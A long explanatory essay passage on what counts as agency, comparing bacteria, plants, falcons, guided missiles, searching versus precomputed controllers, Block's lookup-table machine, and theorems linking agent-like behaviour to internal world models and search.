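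*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it continually makes its own membrane and internal chemistry.

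*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. They consider two stronger requirements but adopt neither. The first is that the system supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still doing something. The second relies on statistics of what influences what, which hardly distinguish a person who dives from one who falls, since gravity dominates both descents.

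*Normativity* means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person's body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of the person's. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow its orbit, a cell can fail to feed itself, and it falls apart if it does.

Norms are not enough without asymmetry. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother is the one who acts. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. It produces itself, drives its own movement, and the movement helps keep it alive.

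The thermostat meets at most one of these conditions. It changes how the heater affects the room, which might count as asymmetry. But its parts don't produce or sustain each other, and it would still work after a year in a drawer. Its norm also comes from the householder, since a room at 5 °C would make the householder cold but wouldn't harm the thermostat.

Many older gas heaters come closer. A small pilot flame warms a thermocouple, which produces a current that holds open the valve that feeds the flame. The flame, the current and the open valve sustain one another, and if one stops, so do the others. This looks like the network of mutually dependent processes that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an individual. But their full definition also requires the system to adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain it, and the heater does not do this. When a draught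 weakens the flame, the valve does not open wider to compensate. It stays as it is until the current fails, then shuts.

That requirement is a problem for the bacterium too. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that the adjustment must come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state. The pathway from receptors to motors looks rather like such a subsystem, because the mechanism described above does not measure how well fed the cell is. Their table of examples avoids the problem by specifying a bacterium whose chemotaxis, or movement along chemical gradients, depends on its metabolism. If a cell's swimming did not depend on its metabolism, it would be much less clear whether the cell qualified, even if the swimming usually led it to food.

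### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge also puts agency far below the level of thought, but he relies more on examples than on conditions. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and a book published the following year, he argues that theories overintellectualize action when they reserve it for creatures with beliefs and intentions. He counts an animal's swimming, eating and mating as actions, and he extends this view to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae.

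According to Burge, the examples all involve functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, which comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from subsystems. When a paramecium eats, it turns its body so that its gullet faces the food, and this counts as action. The passage of proteins through its membrane does not, because it happens only in a part of the organism. Burge also doesn't count some behaviour of whole animals as action, such as shivering and sneezing.

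*E. coli* fits the examples well, since its whole body moves when it swims. The thermostat is not an organism, so it has no organism's functions to serve. But a central switch governs everything it does, so it might do better than the bacterium if central control were the only test.

Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that this test doesn't separate actions from other behaviour as Burge intends. In a paramecium the obvious centre is the nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate almost every process in the cell, including those that Burge does not count as actions. It also has little direct control over swimming, which depends more on the cell membrane and the flexible skeleton inside the cell. A bacterium has no nucleus. In animals the natural candidate is the central nervous system, but it also controls shivering and sneezing. If central control means control by one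 of these parts, the test misclassifies some behaviour.

Burge could reply that he offered a rough guide to the examples, not a definition, and that coordination need not come from one organ. Pollon accepts that no single organ is required but thinks this makes the account trivial, because no finding about an organism could count against it. Pollon's objection seems right about the criterion, but it doesn't undermine the examples. Anyone who denies that a paramecium does anything when it turns to eat still has to explain what the turning lacks.

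Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He identifies basic agency with an organism's movement toward the best overall place for it, given needs that may conflict. His examples are a swimming alga, *Chlamydomonas*, and a water flea, *Daphnia*, which use several kinds of sensory information and trade one need off against another. An organism can do this without representing the alternatives, since several influences can act on its movement at once. But the proposal requires an organism to change its location, which a rooted plant can't do.

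### Growth toward light and toward food

Growth toward light is a good test of Demski's comparison between plants and very complex thermostats, because biologists have studied it since the nineteenth century. Charles Darwin and his son Francis put opaque caps on the tips of grass seedlings and reported in 1880 that the seedlings stopped bending toward a lamp, although the bending takes place lower down. Covering the lower part did not have the same effect, so a signal must travel from the tip to the part that bends.

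The hormone auxin is the main signal that makes a shoot bend toward light. When receptors detect blue light from one side, more auxin accumulates on the shaded side and the cells there lengthen more, so the shoot bends. As it turns, the difference between its two sides shrinks and the bending slows. This is negative feedback, and the plant does not need to store an angle or an image of the light source. Gravity also affects this growth, so the shoot may settle at an angle that neither light nor gravity would produce alone.

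The plant seems to meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, since it makes and repairs itself, changes its exposure by growing, and needs the light it grows toward. They say that life is sufficient for agency wherever a living thing must regulate its interactions with its environment, but that life may not be necessary. According to Pollon, Burge denies that plants show any behaviour, which is not the usual view among biologists. Part of this disagreement is about whether growth counts as doing something. A shoot can't undo its growth as a bacterium can undo a run, but it can bend again, and slowness alone is a poor reason to deny that something acts.

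Root growth provides the more interesting evidence, because researchers have described it as plants making choices. In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, where they might get enough nutrients to survive. When the average was high, they favoured the constant pot.

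The plants could produce this pattern without comparing the pots. Suppose that roots grow by 1, 2 and 5 units at nutrient levels 1, 2 and 3, and by 10, 13 and 14 units at levels 7, 8 and 9. In the poor case, the constant pot stays at level 2 and yields 2 units, while the variable pot alternates between levels 1 and 3 and yields 3 on average. In the rich case, the constant pot stays at level 8 and yields 13 units, while the variable pot alternates between levels 7 and 9 and yields 12 on average. Each root responds only to the nutrients around it, and the "preference" comes from the shape of the growth curve. Dener and colleagues point out that non-linear responses to nitrogen, in single roots and across the plant, may explain some of their result.

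The evidence for learning in plants is weaker. Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings could learn to associate a breeze with light and grow accordingly. Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and a scorer who did not know how each had been treated, but could not reproduce the result. Even a successful replication would not show that plants weigh alternatives, because an association can change a response without any weighing.

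### Agency without deliberation

If the bacterium is an agent, search is not necessary for agency. The plant is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The three conditions refer only to how a system maintains itself now, so they do not support the reply that evolution did the searching. Barandiaran and colleagues take seriously the possibility of synthesizing very simple cells in a laboratory, and such a cell could meet the conditions without having any ancestors. Anyone who thinks it would lack agency until its lineage had evolved for a while needs to explain what the ancestors would add.

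Some biologists would rather not use the word "agency" for bacteria, because natural selection already explains why bacteria swim toward food and calling them agents adds nothing testable. These sceptics accept that the cell regulates its own movement and that its survival depends on the result, but they dispute whether "agency" is a useful name for this. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) is more favourable to the idea, but it also states that there is no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

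A deeper reply is that bacteria can be called agents, but that the word has two senses. People care about agency largely because of choice and responsibility. If a cell swims up a gradient of attractant into a poison that it can't detect, it has failed by its own standard, but nobody would say that it should have known better. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) draws roughly this distinction. He considers bacteria too adaptive to be mere machines and calls them adaptive agents, but he denies that they are cognitive agents, because they lack an open-ended ability to respond to rational norms. A person can learn that a food is poisonous and refuse it, or refuse it because it belongs to someone else.

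Miehling and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy in *means*, which is the ability to find one's own way to a given goal, and autonomy in *ends*, which is having goals of one's own. The bacterium has some claim to ends of its own, since they arise from what it needs to survive, but it has very few ways to pursue them. A chess program can find many ways to win, but its designers gave it that goal. A scale of agency will therefore rank the two differently depending on which kind of autonomy it measures.

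Fulda and Pollon both see a continuum between simple organisms and people, but this is compatible with two separate senses, because people can also do much more. Pollon rightly points out that a person who crosses the kitchen for a drink is also moving to a better place, but that person can consider whether the drink belongs to a flatmate.

So the reply succeeds in limiting what we can conclude from bacteria. We can conclude that something can act for its own ends without searching, but not whether responsibility requires search. Even if it does, it can't require a search before every act. A driver who runs a red light out of inattention hasn't compared any options, but we still hold the driver responsible because a driver is able to pay attention and think about what might happen.

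## Guided missiles and controllers whose plans were computed in advance

A guided missile steers by a rule that engineers chose before launch, whereas a bacterium's way of steering evolved. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski guesses that missiles plan by formula instead of search. That guess fits one very common guidance rule, although the rule needs even less of a world model than Demski supposes.

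### How a falcon or a missile intercepts its target

The rule is *proportional navigation*, and it relies on the *line of sight*, the straight line from the pursuer to the target. If two bodies moving at steady speeds are going to collide, the line between them gets shorter but keeps pointing the same way. Sailors use this fact to recognise a ship on a collision course. A pursuer needs a collision, so it has nothing to correct while its line of sight keeps the same direction. When the line starts to rotate, the pursuer turns the same way:

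*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration that turns the pursuer, *V* is the closing speed (how fast the distance to the target is shrinking), *ω* is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, and *N* is a constant, often between 3 and 5 in missiles.

Suppose a falcon is closing on a pigeon at 20 metres a second, and its line of sight to the pigeon is rotating at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) a second. With *N* = 3, the falcon turns with an acceleration of 3 × 20 × 0.1 = 6 m/s². If it is flying at about 20 metres a second, its heading turns at 0.3 radians a second, three times as fast as the line of sight. If the pigeon swerves, the line of sight rotates faster and the falcon turns harder, without having to predict where the pigeon will go.

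Real falcons fly much like this. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017), in *Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons*, put GPS loggers and cameras on peregrines that were attacking stationary targets, moving targets and live prey. Proportional navigation fitted the final part of the attacks extremely well. Earlier researchers had looked for a geometric pattern in the path, such as a constant line between bird and prey. Taylor says in WGBH's *Peregrine falcons attack like missiles to grab prey midair, scientists find* (2017) that this pattern appears toward the end, but that "it doesn't tell you how the bird is actually controlling its flight". Similarly, the fitted rule describes how the bird turns but doesn't establish how it chooses its turns, because a bird that imagined several paths and picked the best one might turn the same way.

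A missile can follow the rule using an estimate of the closing speed and a seeker that measures how fast it must swivel to stay pointed at the target. The missile doesn't need to represent the target's current or future position. Some missiles estimate the target's position and acceleration, and these have the kind of world model that Demski describes.

### The planning behind the formula

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to minimise a chosen quantity, yields the same formula with *N* = 3. Suppose the prey keeps a steady course and the falcon, if it stopped turning now, would miss it by *Z* metres in *T* seconds. The problem is to find the manoeuvre that makes up those *Z* metres sideways with the smallest total squared acceleration, a measure of effort that gives extra weight to hard turns.

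Early effort does more than late effort. If the falcon gains a sideways speed of one metre a second with two seconds left, it ends up two metres further over. With half a second left, the same gain moves it only half a metre. The cheapest plan therefore makes the acceleration proportional to the time remaining. Adding up the effect of this plan over the whole flight, and requiring the total to equal *Z*, gives the acceleration for the present moment:

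*a* = 3*Z* / *T*²

If the angles are small, the line of sight rotates at *ω* = *Z* / (*V* × *T*²), so the same acceleration is 3 × *V* × *ω*.

If the falcon in the example is 40 metres from the pigeon, it has two seconds left and, without accelerating, would miss by 20 × 0.1 × 2² = 8 metres. The plan with the smallest total squared acceleration over those two seconds starts at 6 m/s² and falls steadily to zero at contact. Its total is 24, compared with 32 for a constant 4 m/s², which would also bring the falcon to the pigeon.

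This derivation covers every way to spread the effort over the flight, so it is planning in the full sense. But a mathematician does it once, on paper, and the pursuer only has to multiply three numbers, so in that sense the planning happens before the flight. The formula doesn't always come from planning, though. Engineers used proportional navigation before anyone derived it this way, and falcons presumably got it from evolution and practice.

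### Two controllers that act alike

A smaller problem allows an exact comparison between searching and using a formula. A controller has to keep a cart near the zero mark on a track. At each step it chooses a push *u* between −1 and 1, which moves the cart from position *x* to *x* + *u*. The step costs

(*x* + *u*)² + *u*²

The first term charges for the cart's distance from zero after the push, and the second charges for effort.

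One controller searches by calculating the penalty for each of 2,001 pushes, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and applies the push with the lowest penalty. When the cart is at 1, leaving it there incurs a penalty of 1 for distance. Pushing it all the way to zero also incurs a penalty of 1, for effort. The best push is −0.5, which incurs 0.25 for the remaining distance and 0.25 for effort, a total of 0.5.

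The other controller applies the rule *u* = −*x*/2, cut off at −1 and 1. The rule comes from setting the derivative of the cost, 2(*x* + *u*) + 2*u*, to zero, which is where the cost is lowest. When the cart is more than 2 from the zero mark, the formula gives a push beyond the limits, and the best permitted push is the hardest one.

If the second controller rounds its answers to the nearest thousandth, and both break ties the same way, they choose the same push at every position. From 6, both move the cart to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then to 0.5 and 0.25. If somebody shoves the cart to 3, both bring it back the same way. An observer who can only move the cart and watch the pushes can't tell the controllers apart. Yet only the first controller is an optimizer under the 2019 definition of Hubinger and colleagues.

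Engineers build controllers of both types. In *model predictive control*, a controller measures the state of a system such as a chemical plant and uses a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next several steps. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and replans. In Demski's terms, this is a control process with a selection process inside it. The searching controller for the cart is a minimal version that looks one step ahead. If it looked two steps ahead, its push would be slightly stronger, −0.6*x*, because reducing the distance now also lowers the cost of the next step.

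Making a new plan at every step can take too long on a cheap chip or for a machine that moves fast. *Explicit* model predictive control solves the planning problem in advance for every state the system may be in. When the model and the limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, the possible states divide into regions, and in each region a linear formula gives the best action. The controller stores these formulas in a table and, while it runs, only has to look up and apply the one for the current state. It is a *precomputed controller*, meaning that it stores the answers a search would have given.

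The cart needs a table with three rows: push by 1 when *x* is below −2, by −*x*/2 when it is between −2 and 2, and by −1 when it is above 2. Larger problems can need far more rows. A ten-step plan in which each push may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Many never occur, but each one that does may need its own row.

### When the cost changes

Now suppose that electricity becomes more expensive and the weight on effort triples, so that each step costs (*x* + *u*)² + 3*u*². Given the new cost, the searching controller evaluates the same 2,001 pushes and immediately starts to use *u* = −*x*/4. The controller with the stored rule continues to use −*x*/2 until somebody redoes the calculus. At position 2, the searching controller pushes by −0.5, for a cost of 3, while the other pushes by −1, for a cost of 4, which is no better than leaving the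 cart alone. At distances of 4 or more, the two controllers agree again because both push as hard as they can.

A controller can also get this flexibility without search. If *w* is the weight on effort, the best push is always −*x*/(1 + *w*), cut off at the limits. A controller that stored this formula and read *w* from a dial would adapt as quickly as the searcher without comparing any options. A controller can be retargeted like this only if it takes the goal as an input, which a formula can do as well as a search.

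The searcher can handle a wider range of goals, though. Suppose we keep the original weights but add a penalty of 10 whenever the cart lands strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. From position 1, the formula still moves the cart to 0.5, for a total cost of 10.5. The searcher moves it to 0.4 or 0.6, for a total cost of 0.52. The searcher doesn't need a new formula, however irregular the new cost is.

This is arguably a difference in agency. The searcher pushes left because pushing left scores best, and a different score would have produced a different push. With the stored rule, the score explains why the designer wrote the rule but no longer affects the push. If acting for a goal requires the goal to affect the action at the time, only the searcher acts for a goal.

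However, a good tool should also be easy to redirect, and a person whose values nobody can rewrite is still an agent. The searcher doesn't revise its own cost function, since somebody else has to supply the new one. The tripled weight therefore shows that the searcher is more flexible for whoever sets its goal, but a further argument is needed to show that this flexibility is evidence of agency.

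Changing the effects of the pushes is a better test of agency, at least by the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, but the searcher does no better on it than the stored rule. Suppose somebody crosses the wires, so that a push of *u* moves the cart to *x* − *u*. The searcher's model still predicts *x* + *u*. From position 1 it chooses −0.5, and the cart moves to 1.5. It then chooses −0.75, the cart moves to 2.25, and before long the controller is pushing the cart away from zero as hard as it can. The stored rule does the same, and both fail in the same way as the thermostat wired to a cooler. A searcher that could learn would only have to correct its model to find the right pushes, but it would need learning as well as search to respond to what its actions do.

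### Block's conversation machine

If neither of the cart's controllers is an agent, that may not seem to matter much, because the cart is so simple. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a lookup table for much more impressive behaviour. He was arguing against the view that being able to respond sensibly to any question is enough for intelligence.

Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that start with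 all three sentences, and so on. The machine searches its list for matching conversations, but it never scores one reply against another.

Such a machine could respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but this isn't evidence that he is clever.

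Block says that Martians with mental mechanisms very different from ours could be as intelligent as people. He concludes only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence. He also denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers, since they could build one that learns and solves problems for itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the fault in the linguistic behaviour of the machine in Block's example, instead of in its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that internal processes matter.

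Block's argument does not automatically apply to agency. By "intelligence" he means something like thought or reason, which a bacterium lacks even if it is an agent. His argument also depends on the programmers having thought of each reply individually. Nobody considered what to do with the cart at position 1.379, yet the rule −*x*/2 gives the right push there. The rule therefore repeats its designers' decisions less directly than the conversation machine does, even though it does no more planning.

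### From behaviour to structure

*Agent structure problem* traces recent interest in whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. He described such an architecture as something like a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He does not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to get one may be for something with an agent-like architecture to search for it.

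Garrabrant's fuller conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a simple program that prints every possible lookup table. Some of those tables would behave like agents, but someone would have to pick them out. The conjecture also needs an independent definition of agent-like behaviour. If we define it as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is trivially true.

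John Wentworth set out a stricter version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof. The theorem would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Proving only that the system behaves as if it contained them would not count. Wentworth rejects the good regulator theorem of 1970 for this reason. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also finds that theorem too weak, and derives a world model in another way.

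Wentworth uses "search" in a broader sense than the one used so far to compare controllers. He defines a search process as a distinct part of a system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan. It doesn't have to try options one by one. The rule −*x*/2 isn't a search in this sense because it takes in no goal. The formula −*x*/(1 + *w*) does take in a goal, but its possible goals differ only in the value of *w*.

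Readers of Wentworth's post proposed counterexamples that have no world model and make no plans. A virus can steer a large human population toward coughing, and a program can wait 24 hours and then take over computers across the internet through a flaw its author discovered. Another reader answered that neither steers robustly, since immune systems adapt and people repair the flaw, whereas a planner could then look for a different one. The same answer applies to precomputed controllers in general. They work well in the circumstances somebody prepared them for, but a theorem about robust steering would be about circumstances nobody had prepared them for.

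Another comment questions whether world models and planning have to be separate parts. It describes a program that repeatedly samples many possible models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models that fit its data better. In the long run, this should lead to the same plan as settling on a view of the world before planning, but that view would not be stored anywhere in the program's memory. The commenter accepts that the program would generally need more computation, so a theorem might still hold for the most efficient programs.

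*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes a way to make the question precise. The proposal is to run each of a large class of policies in many environments, discard those that perform poorly, and ask how much agent structure the rest have. Agent structure here means a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The environments have to be varied, or simple tricks will succeed. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall will always find the way out.

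The cart raises the same problem. A perfect policy for it fits on one line and involves no search, so a filter that kept only short, successful programs could keep the stored rule and discard the program that searches. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is meant for harder tasks, but it does mean that its premise cannot be good performance alone. The post itself doesn't state a conjecture, and it leaves open the possibility that some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

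### How big the table would have to be

The most common objection to lookup tables is that they would be impossibly large. To consider this objection, Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A one-hour conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

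Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a good reply for his purpose, but a table that can't exist is no reason to doubt that a real system contains a search. Block also suggests that tricks could make the table small enough to be feasible if it only had to imitate an ordinary, easily bored human, though he admits that they would only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

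Adlam and colleagues illustrate the practical objection with the choice between walking and taking the bus. A table would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. With twenty such factors and ten levels of each, that is 10²⁰ entries. A system that handles every combination has to contain something more compact, such as the information that rain makes walking worse and delays make the bus worse.

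In some cases we can even prove that a program is not a table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) works out the smallest possible size of a table that stores *n* inputs together with their outputs. If all of them are different, the table has 2*n* entries, and even with the best possible compression it takes up at least

2*n* × log₂(2*n*)

bits. Suppose a program is 10,000 bits long and we test it on 502 inputs, with every input and output different. A table of the results would take up at least 10,011 bits, so if the program gets them all right, it can't be only a table. It might still contain a table as one of its parts, or compute some other function that happens to give the same answers on the inputs tested.

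A reader of that post objected that calculating a function is, for most practical purposes, a very good way of compressing its table. The post's author agreed that the difference hardly matters if two programs give the same output for every possible input. But a finite table will usually lack rows for some inputs, and knowing that a program is a table helps us predict that it will fail on them. The cart's stored rule has a similar limitation if we treat the cost function as one of the inputs, because it has an answer for every position but only for one cost function.

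These arguments about size work against tables but are much weaker against formulas. Proportional navigation is a one-line formula that covers an unlimited number of pursuits, and a program that simulated possible flight paths would be longer. Proving that a compact and successful system must search would require showing that its task has no compact formula. That may well be true of some tasks, but it isn't true of pursuing a target on a steady course.

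### Where the answers came from

The other common reply is that something must have searched to fill the table. *Selection vs Control* makes a similar point about controllers in general, which people very often design by searching. The search may happen in the world, as in natural selection, or in a model, as when engineers train a neural network to control a robot in a physics simulation. Engineers have also trained chess networks to reproduce the output of a searching program.

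This is plausible as a rule about how controllers usually come about, but it isn't a necessary truth. Block recognises that it is logically possible for his machine's strings to come into existence without programmers. The rule also doesn't hold for the cart, at least if search means comparing candidates. Whoever derived −*x*/2 planned by setting a derivative to zero and solving an equation, and didn't need to try any pushes.

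Even when a search did fill the table, the system using the table need not have the search's properties. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio. A radio also gives sensible answers without any intelligence of its own, but the person at the other end hears each question before answering it. The programmers of the conversation machine finished their work before the conversation began, so they can't respond to anything the interrogator types. Similarly, a controller linked to a remote computer that runs searches would start using −*x*/4 as soon as that computer received the new cost. A controller with only the stored rule would not, even if the same computer had produced the rule by searching the day before.

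## Agents that must reach many different goals

The cart's stored rule works as long as the cost function it was made for doesn't change. But many systems have goals that aren't known in advance. A navigation app gets a new destination from each user, and an animal that has left its burrow for water may suddenly have to run for cover. These cases are the best argument for internal search, because a stored rule helps only with goals that were anticipated when it was made.

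### Searching a map and searching the world

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth asks where the options that an optimizer compares are located. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the one closest to a reference weight without exceeding it.

One way is to use a balance. We take the rocks one at a time, throw away any heavier than the reference weight, and keep any other rock that outweighs the best so far. Wentworth calls this search in the *territory*, meaning the world itself. The other way is to weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. This is search in a *map*, and it requires the extra step of going back to the pile to fetch the rock.

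With 1,000 rocks, the balance takes between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, and we have to start again for each new reference weight. Filling in the spreadsheet takes 1,000 weighings, but we only do it once. If it lists the masses in order, about ten comparisons will place any new reference weight, because each comparison halves the remaining list. We can also use the spreadsheet to answer questions that nobody had in mind during the weighing, such as which rocks add up to 50 kilograms. Wentworth calls the map "a capital investment". We could line up the real rocks in order too, but we can rarely rearrange the world so freely.

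Using a map requires us to trust more than using a balance, where we only have to trust the balance itself. The scale used to make the map may drift or be too coarse, the file may become corrupted, and somebody may fetch the wrong rock. A map must also contain the right kind of information. As one reader of the post pointed out, a list of masses won't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

Wentworth thinks people usually have this distinction in mind when they contrast selection with control. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Demski counts natural selection as a selection process even though it tries out living organisms, not entries in a model. Wentworth's version still explains why Demski found the missile's guidance so hard to measure, since the flights the missile didn't make exist only in somebody's model.

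Other readers doubted that the distinction is sharp. They correctly noted that a spreadsheet is also part of the world, and that a missile could fly to the target area by GPS and then find the target with its sensors. It still matters where a system makes its mistakes. A robot that tries a dead end in a real maze loses time and battery power and may fall into a pit, while trying it on a map takes only a fraction of a second.

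### The size of a table and the size of a map

Stored answers quickly become impractical as the number of goals and situations grows. Suppose a robot moves through a maze of 100 cells, one cell at a time, in any of four directions. A table of moves for one destination needs 100 entries, one for each cell the robot may be in. A table that covers every destination needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. If the maze also has ten doors, each of which may be open or shut, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of doors, and the table needs 10,000 × 1,024 = 10,240,000 entries.

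A map needs only ten switches for the doors and 400 entries that record whether a wall blocks each of the four moves from each cell. An eleventh door would double the size of the table but add only one switch to the map.

With a map, the robot also needs a program that works out a route, for example by searching outward from the destination cell by cell until it reaches the robot. This may take hundreds of steps of computation, whereas the table takes one. Designers of route planners face the same choice. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares methods on the road network of Western Europe. A full table gives an answer in the time of a single memory access, but the shortest routes from every point in the network must be computed first. For a network with a million junctions, the table would have a trillion entries. Other methods make different compromises between memory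 and computing time.

Whether the robot needs a map also depends on the walls. In an empty hall of 100 cells, the rule "move to the destination's column, then to its row" works for all 10,000 combinations of position and destination. A map is most useful when there are many possible goals and the world is too irregular for a simple rule.

### The good regulator theorem

The maze example suggests that a map is useful, but it doesn't prove that every capable system has one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove something close to this, concluding that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

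In the theorem, a regulator and a system together determine an outcome, and the regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*, and the sum is over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 bits if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

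Suppose that the system is in a certain state, and the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. The regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that minimizes this entropy therefore never mixes outcomes in a single state. If several actions lead to the same outcome, we can simplify the regulator by keeping one of them and dropping the rest. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

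In this sense, having a model means little more than not acting at random. The cart's rule *u* = −*x*/2 is a model of the cart, since it assigns one push to each position. *General agents contain world models* objects that a regulator doing the same thing in every state would also qualify. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) similarly argues that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates their result, since they accept that an equally successful regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex.

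In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. One reader of the post questioned whether low entropy is good, giving the example of streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that never cleans them makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good regulator. Another reader replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular. Wentworth pointed out that one can define the outcome so that lowering its entropy means getting what one wants, but agreed that the original proof doesn't do this.

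### Remembering before the task is known

Wentworth's repaired theorem adds a delay. The regulator first receives some information about the system and keeps part of that information. Later it receives more information, which determines the task it faces, and then it acts. The problem is to work out what it has to keep from the first stage.

Suppose a walker looks at the morning sky. One kind of sky means a 60 percent chance of rain, and another means 70 percent. If the walker only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth taking when the chance is above 50 percent, the walker can forget which sky it was. But if a friend may offer a bet that is worth accepting only when the chance of rain is above 65 percent, the walker has to remember which sky it was. If the friend may offer bets at any odds, the walker has to remember the exact probability.

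The theorem assumes that the regulator acts optimally, receives its information in at least two stages, stores as little as it can, and faces a varied enough set of possible tasks. The set is varied enough if, whenever two observations support different beliefs about the system, at least one task requires different actions after them. Under these conditions, the regulator stores something equivalent to the *posterior*, the probability of each state of the system given the information received in the first stage.

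This is much closer to what people normally mean by a model. But the theorem's conditions are hard to meet, since few real systems act optimally and none has to store only the minimum information it needs. A walker with spare memory could store a photograph of the sky and decide just as well. The theorem also describes what the regulator remembers, but not how it uses that memory to choose an action.

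The later information doesn't have to be an instruction. In Wentworth's mathematics, the regulator scores outcomes the same way throughout, and only the situation changes. The theorem therefore applies to a system with one fixed goal, provided the system can't predict what the goal will require.

### Recovering a map from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not assume that the agent acts optimally or uses minimal memory. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action do not change over time, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal, and the goal and the history of events together determine its next action.

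A goal may require something now, at the next step or eventually. It may also combine several requirements in sequence and offer alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence, which is three here.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂*, with an error of at most

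|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so *δ* is 0.5. The estimate is within 0.1 of the truth if the agent does this for all goals up to depth 101, and within 0.01 if it does this for all goals up to depth 10,001.

An experimenter can find the estimate just by giving the agent goals and looking at its first action. Suppose a door in the maze sticks, so that an attempt to go through it succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenter tells the agent to move left or right and then try the door ten times. If it moves left, it succeeds by getting through at most *k* times, and if it moves right, by getting through more than *k* times. A good agent chooses the direction that is more likely to succeed.

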